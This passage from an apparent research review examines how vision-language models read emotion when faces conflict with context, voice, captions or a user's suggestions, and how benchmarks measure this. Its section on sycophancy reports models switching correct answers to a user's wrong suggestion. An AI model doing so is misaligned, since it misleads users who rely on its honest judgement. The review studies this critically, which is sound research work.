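| Outcome (safety and expectation stories) | 76.1 | 90.4 (GPT-4) |
| Whether the outcome suited the person's goal | 86.1 | 88.6 (GPT-4) |
| Whether the person felt in control | 72.8 | 86.8 (Claude) |
| Whether the outcome was safe | 70.3 | 60.9 (Claude) |

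The models thus often agreed with the majority about as often as people agreed with one another, and sometimes more often, which is possible when the answer key is a majority vote. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with the majority by 6.9 percentage points on average.

Adding the faces raised agreement on emotions by 8.9 points, so the pictures probably helped. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the models can combine faces with the other information. However, each face expressed the emotion that theory predicted from the story, so the study did not deliberately test cases where the two cues conflicted. It also had no questions that showed only the face. A model could have gained those points by naming the expression and ignoring the story whenever the face was clear.

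The faces didn't always help. On the goal and control stories, Claude's agreement about the outcome fell from 87 to 73 per cent when the researchers added faces, while GPT-4 still matched or exceeded the agreement among people. All three models are now old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Trusting an inexpressive face less

Han and Gratch (2025), in *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, proposed that people rely more on a face when it is very expressive and more on the situation when it is not. They tested whether a VLM would agree better with people if it did the same.

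Han and Gratch took their videos from the USC Split-Steal corpus, which shows people playing a game for lottery tickets. In each round, two players separately decide whether to split a pot or try to steal it. A player who steals from one who offers to split takes everything. They used 100 seven-second clips of players learning the result, 25 for each combination of choices.

Annotators gave 20 ratings per clip for valence (how positive or negative the player seemed) and for the basic emotions. They saw only the video, only a description of the game and its result, or both. The ratings made with both served as the answer key, so the key reflects the emotion annotators perceived in context, not what the player felt.

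Software scored each clip for expressivity from movements of the face, head and eyes. For the most expressive third of the clips, 82 per cent of the judgements made with both cues were closer to the judgements of the face alone than to those of the situation alone. For the least expressive third, the two cues had about equal influence. The researchers therefore gave the face a weight w that rises with expressivity from 0.5 to 1, and changed the rule to

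P(e | s, f) ∝ P(e | f)^w P(e | s)^(1−w) / P(e)

With human ratings as the inputs, this version predicted valence better than the original rule, with a correlation of 0.870 instead of 0.743. But the weights also make the rule more cautious whenever the cues agree. In the prizewinner example, a w of 0.5 treats the face and the situation equally, yet gives 60 per cent happy instead of 69, because both exponents are now below 1. Some of the improvement may come from this caution, which is plausible because Ortega and colleagues found that a plain average predicts groups well. Using a w of 0.5 for every clip would show how much expressivity itself contributes. Han and Gratch also chose the range of w to suit the same 100 clips on which they tested it, and they call the method a heuristic.

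In the VLM experiment, GPT-4o mini received four frames from each clip. The prompt told it to judge the face alone, then the result of the game alone, and then combine the two. In the adjusted version, the prompt also gave the expressivity score and told the model to favour the face when the score was high and the situation when it was low. The table shows how the model's judgements correlated with people's.

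| What GPT-4o mini used | Valence | Basic emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 0.201 | 0.511 |
| Face and situation | 0.584 | 0.600 |
| Face and situation, with expressivity score | 0.680 | 0.661 |

For valence, knowing the result of the game helped far more than the expressivity score did. Adding the score raised the correlation further, from 0.584 to 0.680. This gain is encouraging but uncertain, because a correlation of 0.584 from 100 clips, counting each clip once, is compatible with a true value of roughly 0.44 to 0.70. The score also contained information about movement that the model could hardly get from four still images, so the gain may come partly from a better description of the face.

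The adjustment gave mixed results when Han and Gratch combined specialised face-reading programs with GPT's judgement of the situation. The correlation for valence rose from 0.528 to 0.584 with EmoNet. It fell from 0.653 to 0.620 with Blueskeye, although the average error shrank slightly.

The independence assumption also looks doubtful in this game. Players watch each other's faces for clues about what the other will do next, so a player who has just stolen the pot has a reason to look friendly. The clips contain many smiles, and Han and Gratch caution that their results might not carry over to situations with a wider range of emotions.

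### Do VLMs weight cues by their reliability?

Han and Gratch told the model which cue to trust. Two studies from 2026 varied the reliability of images and text to test whether VLMs, without being told to, adjust how much they rely on each. Neither study used faces or emotions, so they test only how VLMs combine cues in general.

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage that supported different answers. An image might show a blue sky, for example, while the passage described a grey one. The researchers blurred the images and replaced random words in the passages, using six levels of each kind of damage. The models' preferences shifted gradually towards whichever source was more intact.

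A gradual shift in the average could come from combining the cues or from following whichever one is stronger on each question. To tell these apart, the researchers used the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication in the rule into addition. They measured each model's preference between the two answers with only the passage, with only the image and with neither, and then predicted its preference with both:

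preference = β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence + prior

For an ideal observer, both weights, β_T and β_V, equal 1. In the example of the prizewinner, the situation contributes ln 9, or 2.20, towards "happy" and the face contributes −ln 4, or −1.39. Their sum, 0.81, corresponds to the same 69 per cent.

With weights fitted to each model and type of question, the formula explained 69 to 86 per cent of the variation in the models' preferences. It explained 48 to 72 per cent with both weights fixed at 1, and a rule that follows the more confident source explained 45 to 61 per cent. The models therefore seem to blend the two sources, but with biased weights. The fitted weights also predicted preferences well when the team blacked out parts of the image and made the passages less relevant, so they are not specific to blur and scrambled words.

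A model can give image evidence more weight than text and still follow the text. Two of the four models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, weighted image evidence more heavily on every type of question. But in undamaged examples the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, because the passage states the answer while the image needs interpretation. In the prizewinner example, a model with a weight of 0.7 on the situation and 1 on the face would still give a 54 per cent probability that she is happy. A description of a situation is often more explicit than a face, so a model that follows the description isn't necessarily giving the face little weight.

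Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, used a task with a numerical answer. Six open models estimated the position of a red mark on a ruled line from a picture and a sentence that gave a slightly different position. The researchers made the mark blurrier or the sentence vaguer. For two cues with independent, bell-shaped errors, an ideal observer gives the image the weight

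w = σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_v²)

where σ_t and σ_v are the typical errors from the text alone and the image alone. If the text is typically off by 0.10 and the image by 0.05, the image should get a weight of 0.8.

All six models gave the image more weight when an ideal observer would, but they adjusted too little. If the ideal observer treats the sentence as a range of equally likely positions, the models' weights changed by between 11 per cent (Phi-4-multimodal) and 82 per cent (Qwen3-VL-32B) of the right amount. This result depends on how one models the text, since two of the models are almost ideal if one assumes that the errors in both cues are bell-shaped.

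Between 39 and 78 per cent of the answers repeated the midpoint of the range in the sentence. An average weight of 0.3 on the image can therefore mean that a model copied the text most of the time and used the image the rest. This seems to conflict with Barua and colleagues' evidence of blending, but they measured probabilities, which can reflect both cues, while Xie and Alanwar recorded only printed answers.

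Results from blurred pictures may not carry over to inexpressive faces. Blur visibly damages an image, whereas a sharp image of a blank face can still reveal little about the person's feelings. A model could therefore learn to discount blurred faces without discounting blank ones. Barua's method would also work on the game clips. Researchers could measure a model's preference from the face alone, from the result alone and from both, then check whether an inexpressive face contributes less evidence.

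### When context changes how a face looks

People's judgements of a face also shift with what they hear. In an experiment for *How Do You Perceive My Face?* (2024), Blume, Qu and colleagues showed people neutral faces of 24 actors while playing a recording of the same actor saying "Kids are playing by the door" in an angry or a happy voice. Participants rated the facial expression on a nine-point scale from very negative to very positive. The 72 people in the final sample rated the same faces one point lower on average with angry speech than with happy speech. The experiment didn't include a silent or neutral recording, so it can't show whether the angry voice lowered the ratings, the happy voice raised them or both.

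Whether this shift is an error depends on the question. Blume and colleagues asked about the expression, which did not change, so the voice biased the answers. If they had asked what the actor seemed to feel, the voice would have been relevant, and the rule would give it a lot of influence because a neutral face provides little evidence about emotion.

A VLM might be given a photograph of a neutral face and told in the prompt that someone has just insulted the person. If it answers that the person is probably angry, it may be combining the evidence sensibly. If it adds that the person's brows are lowered when they aren't, the prompt has changed its description of the face.

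## When the face disagrees with the words or the voice

A neutral face gives little evidence, so an observer can reasonably rely on other cues. The judgement is harder when the face clearly shows one feeling and the words or the voice express another. *EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a speaker whose words are affectionate and whose voice is subdued, but whose reddened eyes and trembling lips suggest distress. Some VLMs take in sound as well as pictures and text, so they receive all these cues. Researchers call each channel of evidence (text, audio or video) a modality, and two recent benchmarks test which modality a model follows when the modalities conflict.

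### Separate labels for words, voice and face

EmoMM contains 4,000 clips, half from CH-SIMS v2.0, a Chinese collection, and half from CMU-MOSI, a collection of English opinion videos. Each clip has an overall label and separate labels for its text, audio and video. The labels are points on a five-step sentiment scale from negative to positive, not names of emotions.

The Chinese collection already had separate labels for each modality. For the English clips, Sun and colleagues had five students rate all the transcripts first, then all the recordings, and finally the videos with the sound off, so that one modality would not influence their rating of another. The team counted a clip as aligned if every modality had the same polarity as the overall label, and as conflicting otherwise. For a third set, they hid one modality at a time, which turned each clip into three incomplete ones. The labels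 record only sentiment, so a sad face and an angry voice count as aligned because both are negative.

### Video's share of the credit

To measure how much each modality helps a model, the team used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. They measured accuracy with every combination of modalities, from none to all three. A modality's contribution is the gain from adding it, averaged over the six orders in which one could add the three. For video (V), with text (T) and audio (A), this comes to

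contribution of V = ⅓ [acc(V) − acc(none)] + ⅙ [acc(T,V) − acc(T)] + ⅙ [acc(A,V) − acc(A)] + ⅓ [acc(T,A,V) − acc(T,A)]

The first and last terms count for more because video comes first in two of the six orders and last in two others.

Suppose a model gets 20 per cent right with no input and 32 per cent with video alone. Adding video to text raises its score from 44 to 47, and adding video to audio raises it from 38 to 41, but adding video to both lowers it from 50 to 47. Video's contribution is then 12/3 + 3/6 + 3/6 − 3/3, or 4 points. The same calculation gives text 14.5 points and audio 8.5, so video gets credit for 15 per cent of the 27-point gain over no input. Its contribution is positive even though the model scores higher with text and audio alone than with all three.

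On EmoMM's aligned clips, text, audio and video contributed about equally, with video's share at 33.3 per cent. On the conflicting clips, video's share fell to 20.8 per cent, and adding video to text and audio lowered the score. Sun and colleagues call this "video contribution collapse".

Some of the drop would occur even in a model that read faces perfectly. If a speaker smiles while complaining and the overall label is negative, a model that correctly reads the smile from the video alone is marked wrong. Accuracy from video alone fell by 16 percentage points between the aligned and conflicting clips, compared with about 10 for text and for audio, perhaps because the face was more often the misleading cue.

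### Following the modality that is right

A second measure avoids this problem by using only clips on which a given modality is right. Sun and colleagues took the clips in which exactly one modality disagreed with the overall label and counted how often the model's answer had the correct polarity. The model was correct 86 per cent of the time when the text was right and 71 per cent when the video was right, with audio in between.

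When only one of the three modalities is wrong, the other two both support the correct answer, so the 71 per cent doesn't show that the model was following the face. The incomplete clips give clearer evidence because they set one correct modality against one incorrect one. On those, the model was correct 81 per cent of the time when the text was right and 58 per cent when the video was right. Accuracy was again highest for text, then audio, then video. Sun and colleagues conclude that models have a stable modality preference: they tend to follow the same modality whenever the cues conflict.

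### Whether favouring the words is a mistake

An ideal observer gives more weight to the more informative cue, so preferring text makes sense if text is usually the best guide. EmoMM's labels make it possible to check whether it is. Sun and colleagues scored how closely each modality's labels match the overall labels by taking the average distance between them in steps, dividing it by four and subtracting the result from 1, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

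| Clips | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Across all 4,000 clips, text scores slightly higher than audio, both at about 0.81, and video scores 0.76. The models favor the three in the same order, so their preference is at least partly justified.

The two languages differ a great deal, though. In the English clips, the face labels hardly predict the overall label. By a rough calculation, random labels in the same proportions as the face labels would score about 0.64, assuming the overall labels are spread evenly over the five steps. A model that ignored the face in these clips would therefore do almost as well. People giving an opinion on camera often state it outright, which would explain why the words predict the overall label so well. The low score for faces may also be partly because the students who rated the faces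 did not help assign the original overall labels.

Text is the least reliable modality in the Chinese clips, so a model that favoured it there would be making a mistake. The published rates combine the two languages, so they can't show whether this happens. Separate rates for each language would be easy to calculate and would help distinguish relying on text when it is good evidence from favouring it regardless.

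### Emotion models that follow the voice

An earlier benchmark, CA-MER, mainly covers conflicts between face and voice. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,500 clips from films and television programmes. Only the face matches the emotion the benchmark treats as correct in 500 clips, only the voice does in another 500, and both do in the other 500.

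CA-MER uses nine categories, including "neutral", so a sad face with a calm voice counts as a conflict. A calm voice is weak evidence against sadness, because people often keep their voices steady when they are upset. Answering "neutral" for such a clip is therefore a clearer mistake than choosing wrongly between a happy face and an angry voice.

Only two of the existing models the team tested on CA-MER take in video, audio and text together. The models wrote free-form descriptions of each clip, and software extracted the emotions they named. Precision is the share of those emotions that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct emotions that the model named.

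| Model | Face is right: precision | Face is right: recall | Voice is right: precision | Voice is right: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-LLaMA | 47.7 | 51.5 | 59.9 | 51.6 |
| ViTA-1.5 | 49.4 | 46.6 | 57.5 | 48.2 |

Han and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on the voice. They cite a 12-point gap in Emotion-LLaMA's accuracy, a measure their table calls precision. But the model's recall was practically the same in both sets, which means it found the correct emotion about as often when only the face showed it, though it named more wrong emotions alongside it. The voice evidently influenced its answers, but the model also used the face.

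The labels are another weakness. GPT-4o first labelled the face and the voice separately. A version of Emotion-LLaMA then labelled the whole clip, and the majority of the three labels became the correct answer. Whenever the face and voice labels differed, Emotion-LLaMA's label determined which one counted as correct. If that label wrongly matched the voice, the clip would be grouped with those where the voice is right, and a model with the same bias would be marked correct for making the same error.

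Three people checked the labels, which should have removed many such errors, although people sometimes accept a suggested label they would not have chosen. ViTA-1.5, which was not used in the labelling, has a similar gap in precision, so the result doesn't depend entirely on using Emotion-LLaMA to evaluate a related model.

The apparent preference for the voice may also be partly a preference for the words. GPT-4o had access to the speakers' words when it labelled the audio, and in one published example it based the label "angry" partly on the speaker's choice of words. If this was common, CA-MER's results are closer to EmoMM's than they appear.

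Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, studied words and tone of voice, but not faces. They scored the words and the sound of each utterance separately for pleasantness, arousal and dominance, and measured mismatch as the distance between the two sets of scores. In three collections of speech, OpenAI's GPT-audio was more likely to misjudge the emotion when the mismatch was greater. The effect was modest. The odds of an error rose by 15 to 25 per cent for each standard deviation of mismatch.

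Jing and Laban also cite evidence that people are often swayed more by tone than by words, while audio models tend to follow the words. In one study, models did so even when instructed to trust the voice. Neither EmoMM nor CA-MER compares the models' preferences with those of people who saw and heard the same clips, so this evidence only suggests that people and models also differ on clips with faces.

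### Too many video tokens

Both benchmark teams think models do worse with video because it takes up so many tokens. Emotion-LLaMA represents a clip with 256 video tokens and a single audio token. ViTA-1.5 uses 2,048 video tokens and 93 audio tokens for an eight-second clip.

A model divides a fixed amount of attention among its tokens, so a modality can receive a lot in total but very little per token. If 250 video tokens share 50 per cent of the attention, each gets 0.2 per cent, while a single audio token with 20 per cent gets a hundred times as much. Sun and colleagues found that the more attention a modality received per token, the more often the model followed that modality when the modality was right. They argue that the useful evidence in a video lies in a few places, such as the eyes and mouth, and that tokens for walls and furniture draw attention away from it.

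Han and colleagues examined clips in which the face showed the correct emotion but Emotion-LLaMA misidentified it. In the model's middle layers, the audio token received more than 15 per cent of the attention, which was more than all the video tokens combined. No single video token received much more than 0.1 per cent.

These patterns fit the explanation but don't establish it. Attention per token tends to be low for any modality with many tokens, whatever the reason for the model's preference. Video is also the least reliable modality in EmoMM overall, so a model could have learned to follow it less for that reason alone. Han and colleagues looked only at errors, so their analysis doesn't show whether attention was distributed differently when the model got such clips right.

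Sun and colleagues therefore used software to find the person in each frame and masked the background, which cut the number of video tokens to roughly that of the audio tokens. Adding the video to the text and audio of conflicting clips had previously lowered the model's scores, but now it raised them. This is better evidence than the correlation, but masking both reduces the number of tokens and removes scenery that might mislead the model about the person's mood. Removing the same number of tokens at random would show whether the number alone matters.

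Han and colleagues trained several versions of Emotion-LLaMA, changing only the number of audio tokens. They repeated the same token up to 256 times, which added no information. Versions with more copies did better when the face was right and worse when the voice was right. The version with 256 copies did better on clips where the face was right than on clips where the voice was right. Its scores on clips without a conflict hardly changed.

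This seems backwards at first, because extra copies of the audio would probably give the voice more influence in a model that had already finished training. If one audio token receives 15 per cent of the attention, and each copy gets the same weight as the original before the model rescales the weights, 256 copies would together receive 98 per cent.

But the team trained each version with its copies in place, and the versions with many copies learned to rely on the voice less. So the balance of tokens during training does affect which modality a model relies on, though it is less clear why. Han and colleagues suggest that models rely more on a compact signal than on a sparse and noisy one, but the copies contain the same information as the original. The researchers also point out that adding copies doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces one bias with another.

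### Steering attention during use

Both teams also tried to correct the preference by redirecting attention while the model processes a clip. Sun and colleagues added a small network, called a router, to two open models and left the models themselves unchanged. The router reads a model's internal state and estimates two things, the probability that the modalities conflict and how far to trust each one. If the probability exceeds 0.7 at some layer, the method adjusts the four attention heads there that differ most from the router's estimate of trust. (Each layer has many heads, which distribute attention in parallel.)

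The size of the adjustment depends on how certain the router is. Suppose a head's preference for video is 10 per cent, the router's estimate is 40 per cent, and the probability of a conflict is 0.9. The researchers set the maximum strength at 0.6, so the method moves the head's target 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent, of the way to the router's estimate:

0.46 × 10 + 0.54 × 40 = 26 per cent

The method then raises the head's scores for video tokens to move it towards that target. A second adjustment favours the video tokens that most influence the answer. The table shows the percentage of clips for which each model chose the right step on the five-step scale, where guessing would average about 20%.

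| Model | Aligned | Conflicting | One modality missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.1 | 46.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with steering | 53.2 | 51.3 | 49.3 |
| VITA-1.5-8B | 53.1 | 47.8 | 42.8 |
| VITA-1.5-8B with steering | 53.8 | 53.0 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.9 | 56.2 | 56.1 |

Steering raised both open models' accuracy on conflicting clips by about 5 percentage points, but Qwen's F1 score on aligned clips, averaged over the five steps, fell from 44.3 to 39.6.

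When the team removed parts of the method, they found that shifting attention between modalities accounted for most of Qwen's gain on conflicting clips. On its own, favouring the important video tokens raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. If background tokens were the main reason for the neglect of video, one would expect this step to help more, although the researchers may have set it too weak.

Some of the gain may have little to do with attention. The router was trained on 70 per cent of EmoMM's clips, including their separate labels, so it could have learned which modality tends to be right in these two collections. The unmodified models had no such training. A classifier trained on the same clips without access to the models' attention might achieve part of the improvement.

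Gemini 3 Pro without steering did better than both open models with it. Its accuracy was less than 4 points lower on conflicting clips than on aligned ones. Steering needs access to a model's internal workings, which companies don't offer, so the attention explanation so far applies only to fairly small open models.

Han and colleagues' method finds attention heads that favour audio more than their layer does overall, and shifts some of their attention to the video. Without retraining, this raised Emotion-LLaMA's average of precision and recall from 49.6 to 52.3 when the face was right, and from 55.8 to 56.1 when the voice was. An older method, which boosts visual tokens in every head, did equally well on the first set but lowered the score on the second to 54.0. So a model can be made to use the face more without getting worse at using the voice. The team's complete system, which adds retraining,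 did better on all three sets, including the one without conflicts, so much of its improvement is probably a general gain in skill.

### Why a conflict doesn't prove concealment

Han and colleagues call CA-MER's majority label the "true emotion", which suggests that the other cue conceals it. In one clip, a woman smiles slightly while speaking in a firm, assertive voice. The clip is labelled "angry", and the dataset explains the mismatch as a deliberate attempt to disguise annoyance. GPT-4o wrote that explanation after receiving the label and an instruction to fit the explanation to it. The woman is an actor playing a part, and nobody had independent evidence of what her character was hiding.

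*Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*, a research proposal by Wang and Zhou (2026), lists other reasons why cues may disagree. The person may have mixed feelings or habitually express emotion in an unusual way, or the situation may affect one cue but not another. For example, a bride may cry while truthfully saying how happy she is.

Sarcastic speakers want others to notice the conflict between their words and their face or voice, as when someone scowls in the pouring rain and says "lovely weather". *To Fuse or to Drop?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such contradictions from milder conflicts, in which one cue is weak or ambiguous. Three older networks for combining modalities, which are not VLMs, averaged 60 per cent accuracy on the mild conflicts and 42 per cent on the severe ones. Clips in the severe group have a modality whose sentiment contradicts the overall label, which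 does not show whether the speaker was trying to deceive anyone.

People can also conceal an emotion without giving conflicting cues. Wang and Zhou give the example of a person who is frightened by a horror film but keeps a neutral face. If that person says nothing or talks calmly, none of the cues disagree. A system that treated conflict as a sign of concealment would miss the people who conceal their feelings best and wrongly flag people who are being sarcastic.

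To test whether a model can detect concealment, researchers would need to know what the person showed, what they felt and whether they were trying to hide it. Wang and Zhou propose establishing the last two through participants' own reports or the design of the experiment, for instance by instructing some of them to hide their reactions. They also warn against using software to turn a sad face into a neutral one, because this creates a conflict with the voice even though the speaker never hid anything.

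EmoMM and CA-MER have no labels for what people actually felt, so they test only perceived emotion. An employer might use a model that classifies a job applicant as hiding her anger because her smile doesn't match her voice. Even a perfect score on both benchmarks would not support that classification.

### Words written on the picture

A still photograph can contain words that contradict the rest of the picture. In a classic test by the psychologist John Ridley Stroop, people have to name the ink colour of a word that names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. The written word makes them slower and less accurate. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to pictures of objects and scenes, testing 47 VLMs with words that matched or contradicted what the pictures showed.

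On the classic version, the models named the ink colour correctly 97 per cent of the time when the word matched it and 93 per cent when it didn't. When the picture showed an object with a word written over it, a mismatch lowered accuracy from 98 per cent to 81. The largest drop on these simpler tasks, from 97 per cent to 56, was for properties that are more a matter of judgement, as when a fancy cake was labelled "plain" or an elated person "miserable".

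The second example is close to reading emotion from a face, but Wang and colleagues don't report emotion separately. They combine it with properties such as style and whether a figure looks good or evil, and a wrong label may overturn a model's judgment of some of these much more easily than others. They also compare wrong labels only with correct ones. A model can answer correctly just by reading a correct label, so the 41-point drop includes the help from correct labels as well as the harm from wrong ones. Scores for the same pictures without any words would show how large each effect is.

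*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger effect in the original colour test with older, smaller models. When the word named a different colour from the ink, CLIP matched the picture to the correct word 98 per cent of the time and to the correct ink colour only about 20 per cent. When the letters were scrambled into a nonsense word, CLIP chose the correct ink colour 78 per cent of the time, so the interference comes mainly from the word's meaning. Many VLMs use CLIP or a similar network as their vision encoder, so they may receive a representation in which the written word already outweighs the ink colour.

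Telling a model to ignore the written word can make it less accurate. Teker and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-7B to name the ink colour in pictures where the written word and the ink colour conflicted. The model was right 60 per cent of the time with a short question, and 31 per cent with a longer one that told it to ignore the word. Across nine further versions of the prompt, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 per cent.

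### Suggestions from the user

The user can also supply the misleading words. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested it in five models that reason before they answer, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions involved reading clocks, interpreting medical images, solving problems with diagrams and judging pictures for social stereotypes. For each model, the team kept only the questions it had answered correctly, then asked them again with a wrong answer suggested by the user.

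A plain statement of the wrong answer had the most effect on four of the five models. It changed between 31 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) and 79 per cent (GPT-5.4-Mini) of correct answers to the one the user had suggested. When the user expressed strong confidence in the wrong answer, GPT-5.4-Mini switched to it only 18 per cent of the time. A plain statement may look like part of the question, whereas "I'm certain that" marks it as an opinion open to dispute.

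The suggestion affected the models' reasoning as well as their final answers. On the problems with diagrams, when Islam and colleagues gave the models back their reasoning from before the suggestion, 79 per cent of the changed answers became correct again. If the same happens with faces, a model might agree that a calm woman is furious and also describe signs of fury that the photograph doesn't show.

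Misleading suggestions alone can't show whether a model is gullible or just responsive to what users tell it. Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) designed *PENDULUM*, a set of about 2,000 questions about pictures, to measure both. Models answer each question without a hint, with a correct hint and with a wrong one. The measure of overall influence adds up the two changes in accuracy:

swing = |acc(correct hint) − acc(no hint)| + |acc(wrong hint) − acc(no hint)|

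If a model scores 70 per cent without a hint, 85 with a correct hint and 40 with a wrong one, its swing is the 15 points gained plus the 30 lost, or 45 points. Rahman and colleagues also count how often a correct hint changes a wrong answer to a correct one, and how often a wrong hint does the reverse.

None of these four studies reports a separate score for emotional faces, so they can't show how much a caption or a user's remark changes the emotion a model attributes to them. The three conditions in *PENDULUM* would suit photographs of expressions, with either hints in the prompt or words written on the picture. The tester would have to ask about the expression and the feeling separately, since a user's remark is relevant only to the feeling.

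## How tests with images differ from text-only theory-of-mind tests

In a test with images, the accompanying text can mislead a model about what the picture shows. It can also let the model answer correctly without using the picture, which makes the score hard to interpret. Text-only tests show how much a model can do with words alone.

### A hidden marble and a frowning woman

Psychologists use short stories to test whether children understand that people can hold mistaken beliefs. In the best known, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. According to *ToM-SSI*, by Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, most theory-of-mind tests for AI models are variations on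 this story.

The story states where the marble was, who moved it and that Sally was away. A reader who assumes that people look for things where they left them can work out the answer, and careful readers should agree on it. No text describes the lowered brows or pressed lips of the woman in the café photograph, so the model has to detect them from the pixels. Even then, it can't deduce "angry" from lowered brows the way it can deduce "basket" from Sally's absence. "Angry" usually counts as correct because most observers would choose it.

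A text-only test can't detect errors that begin with a missed frown or glance. Another weakness is that the model may already know the story. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, solved about 75 per cent of standard false-belief tasks, roughly the level of a six-year-old. It also cites a paper by Tomer Ullman in which trivial changes to such tasks made language models fail. For instance, if Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a glass box while Sally is away, Sally can see it there when she returns, but a model that has learned the usual ending may still answer that she will look in the basket.

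Tests with pictures often depend on text too. Al Nazi and colleagues wrote questions about photographs, including some about false beliefs. A still photograph can't show how someone came to hold a false belief, so the question has to state what the person doesn't know. For example, a photograph might show guests crouching behind a sofa while a man opens his front door, and the question might add that nobody has told him about the party. The model then has to set aside what it can see and answer from the man's point of view. False-belief questions were the hardest of the six types, and the ten models scored between 19 and 83 per cent on them.

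Sometimes the text accompanying an image states the mental event itself. *CoMMET* (2026), a benchmark with pictures that covers seven kinds of mental state and moral reasoning, includes a line saying that a character called Leo "saw a cool blue robot and changed his mind", so a reader can know this without seeing his face. According to *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), each video in *MMToM-QA*, a test about people searching for household objects, comes with a written description of the scene and the person's actions.

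### Emotional intelligence without faces

Language models do very well on text-only emotion questions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five tests that psychologists use on people to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the tests' original validation studies.

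Only two of the five tests are about identifying what someone feels. The other three are about the best way to handle an emotion, such as what to do when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. On the first two, the models scored 78 and 85 per cent and people scored 60 and 67, a lead of 18 points on each, compared with 25 across all five tests.

In one text-only item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In a longer one, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. The test-taker reads that she feels like singing and dancing, that her heart beats faster, and that she closes her eyes and wishes the moment could last forever. A photograph of that moment would show a woman in a crowd with her eyes closed, and an observer might think she was tired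 or unwell. With the written description, the test-taker doesn't have to recognise what is visible and has much less to interpret.

Two of the five tests, on regulating one's own emotions and managing other people's, come from a larger set that also includes a test of recognising emotions from nonverbal cues. Schlegel and colleagues did not use that test, so the 81 per cent figure does not measure the ability to read emotions from faces, voices or posture.

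The answer keys may also favour the models. Experts or psychological theories define the correct answers, and language models are trained on far more psychology than most students or online workers, who made up much of the human samples, have read. Three of the tests are available online, so some items may have been in the models' training data. But ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, which were about as hard for people as the originals, with average scores of 63 and 62 per cent. Raters found that 88 per cent of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original. It seems unlikely that ChatGPT-4 could have done that by recall alone.

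### Withholding the pictures

A tester can find out how much of a score depends on pictures by asking the same questions without them. The score without pictures is the text-only baseline, and the difference is the visual gain:

visual gain = score with pictures − text-only baseline

A model that scores 70 per cent with the pictures and 62 per cent without them gains 8 points from the pictures, even if random guessing would score only 25 per cent.

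*MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,335 questions that annotators wrote about 168 short films with human actors. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. One question is why a woman didn't protect herself from a man. The right answer is that he came up behind her and she didn't see him.

In an early trial, models given only the question and answer options, without the video or dialogue, chose correctly 55 to 61 per cent of the time. The team therefore added a language model to the annotation software. It answered each new question six times without any context, and if it was right at least five times, the software flagged the wrong options as too easy to rule out. This lowered the models' scores from the options alone to between 35 and 40 per cent, still well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

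The table shows how four models' scores rose as they received more evidence. The transcript and video cover only the scene the question is about.

| Model | Question and options | With transcript | With transcript and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 40.1 | 45.6 | 52.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.3 | 45.4 | 51.8 |
| LongVA-7B | 34.9 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 |

On average, these models scored 23 points above chance. About half of that, 12 points, came from the wording of the questions and options and required no knowledge of the film. The dialogue added another 6 points and the video another 5.

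Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested nine models with and without the video, and adding it raised scores by 3 to 10 points. The best model, LLaVA-Video-72B, scored 62 per cent without the video and 68 per cent with it. Three people who answered a sample of 100 questions averaged 86 per cent. When the models received the whole film up to the end of the scene, most gained less from the video, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 3 points lower with it than without it.

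Annotators also tagged questions that depend on particular cues. Adding video raised the models' scores by an average of 7.9 points on questions that depend on body language and 6.5 points on those that depend on facial expression or gaze. The second gain is surprisingly small, since the nine models gained about 6 points on average across all questions. If they had been reading faces well, video should have helped much more on the face and gaze questions.

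Some of the gain from video may come from seeing who is who rather than from reading expressions. Many questions identify characters by their appearance, such as "the woman with the ponytail", and a transcript doesn't show which lines are hers. The models received only 64 evenly spaced frames per question, which can miss a brief glance, but adding more frames did not improve the scores.

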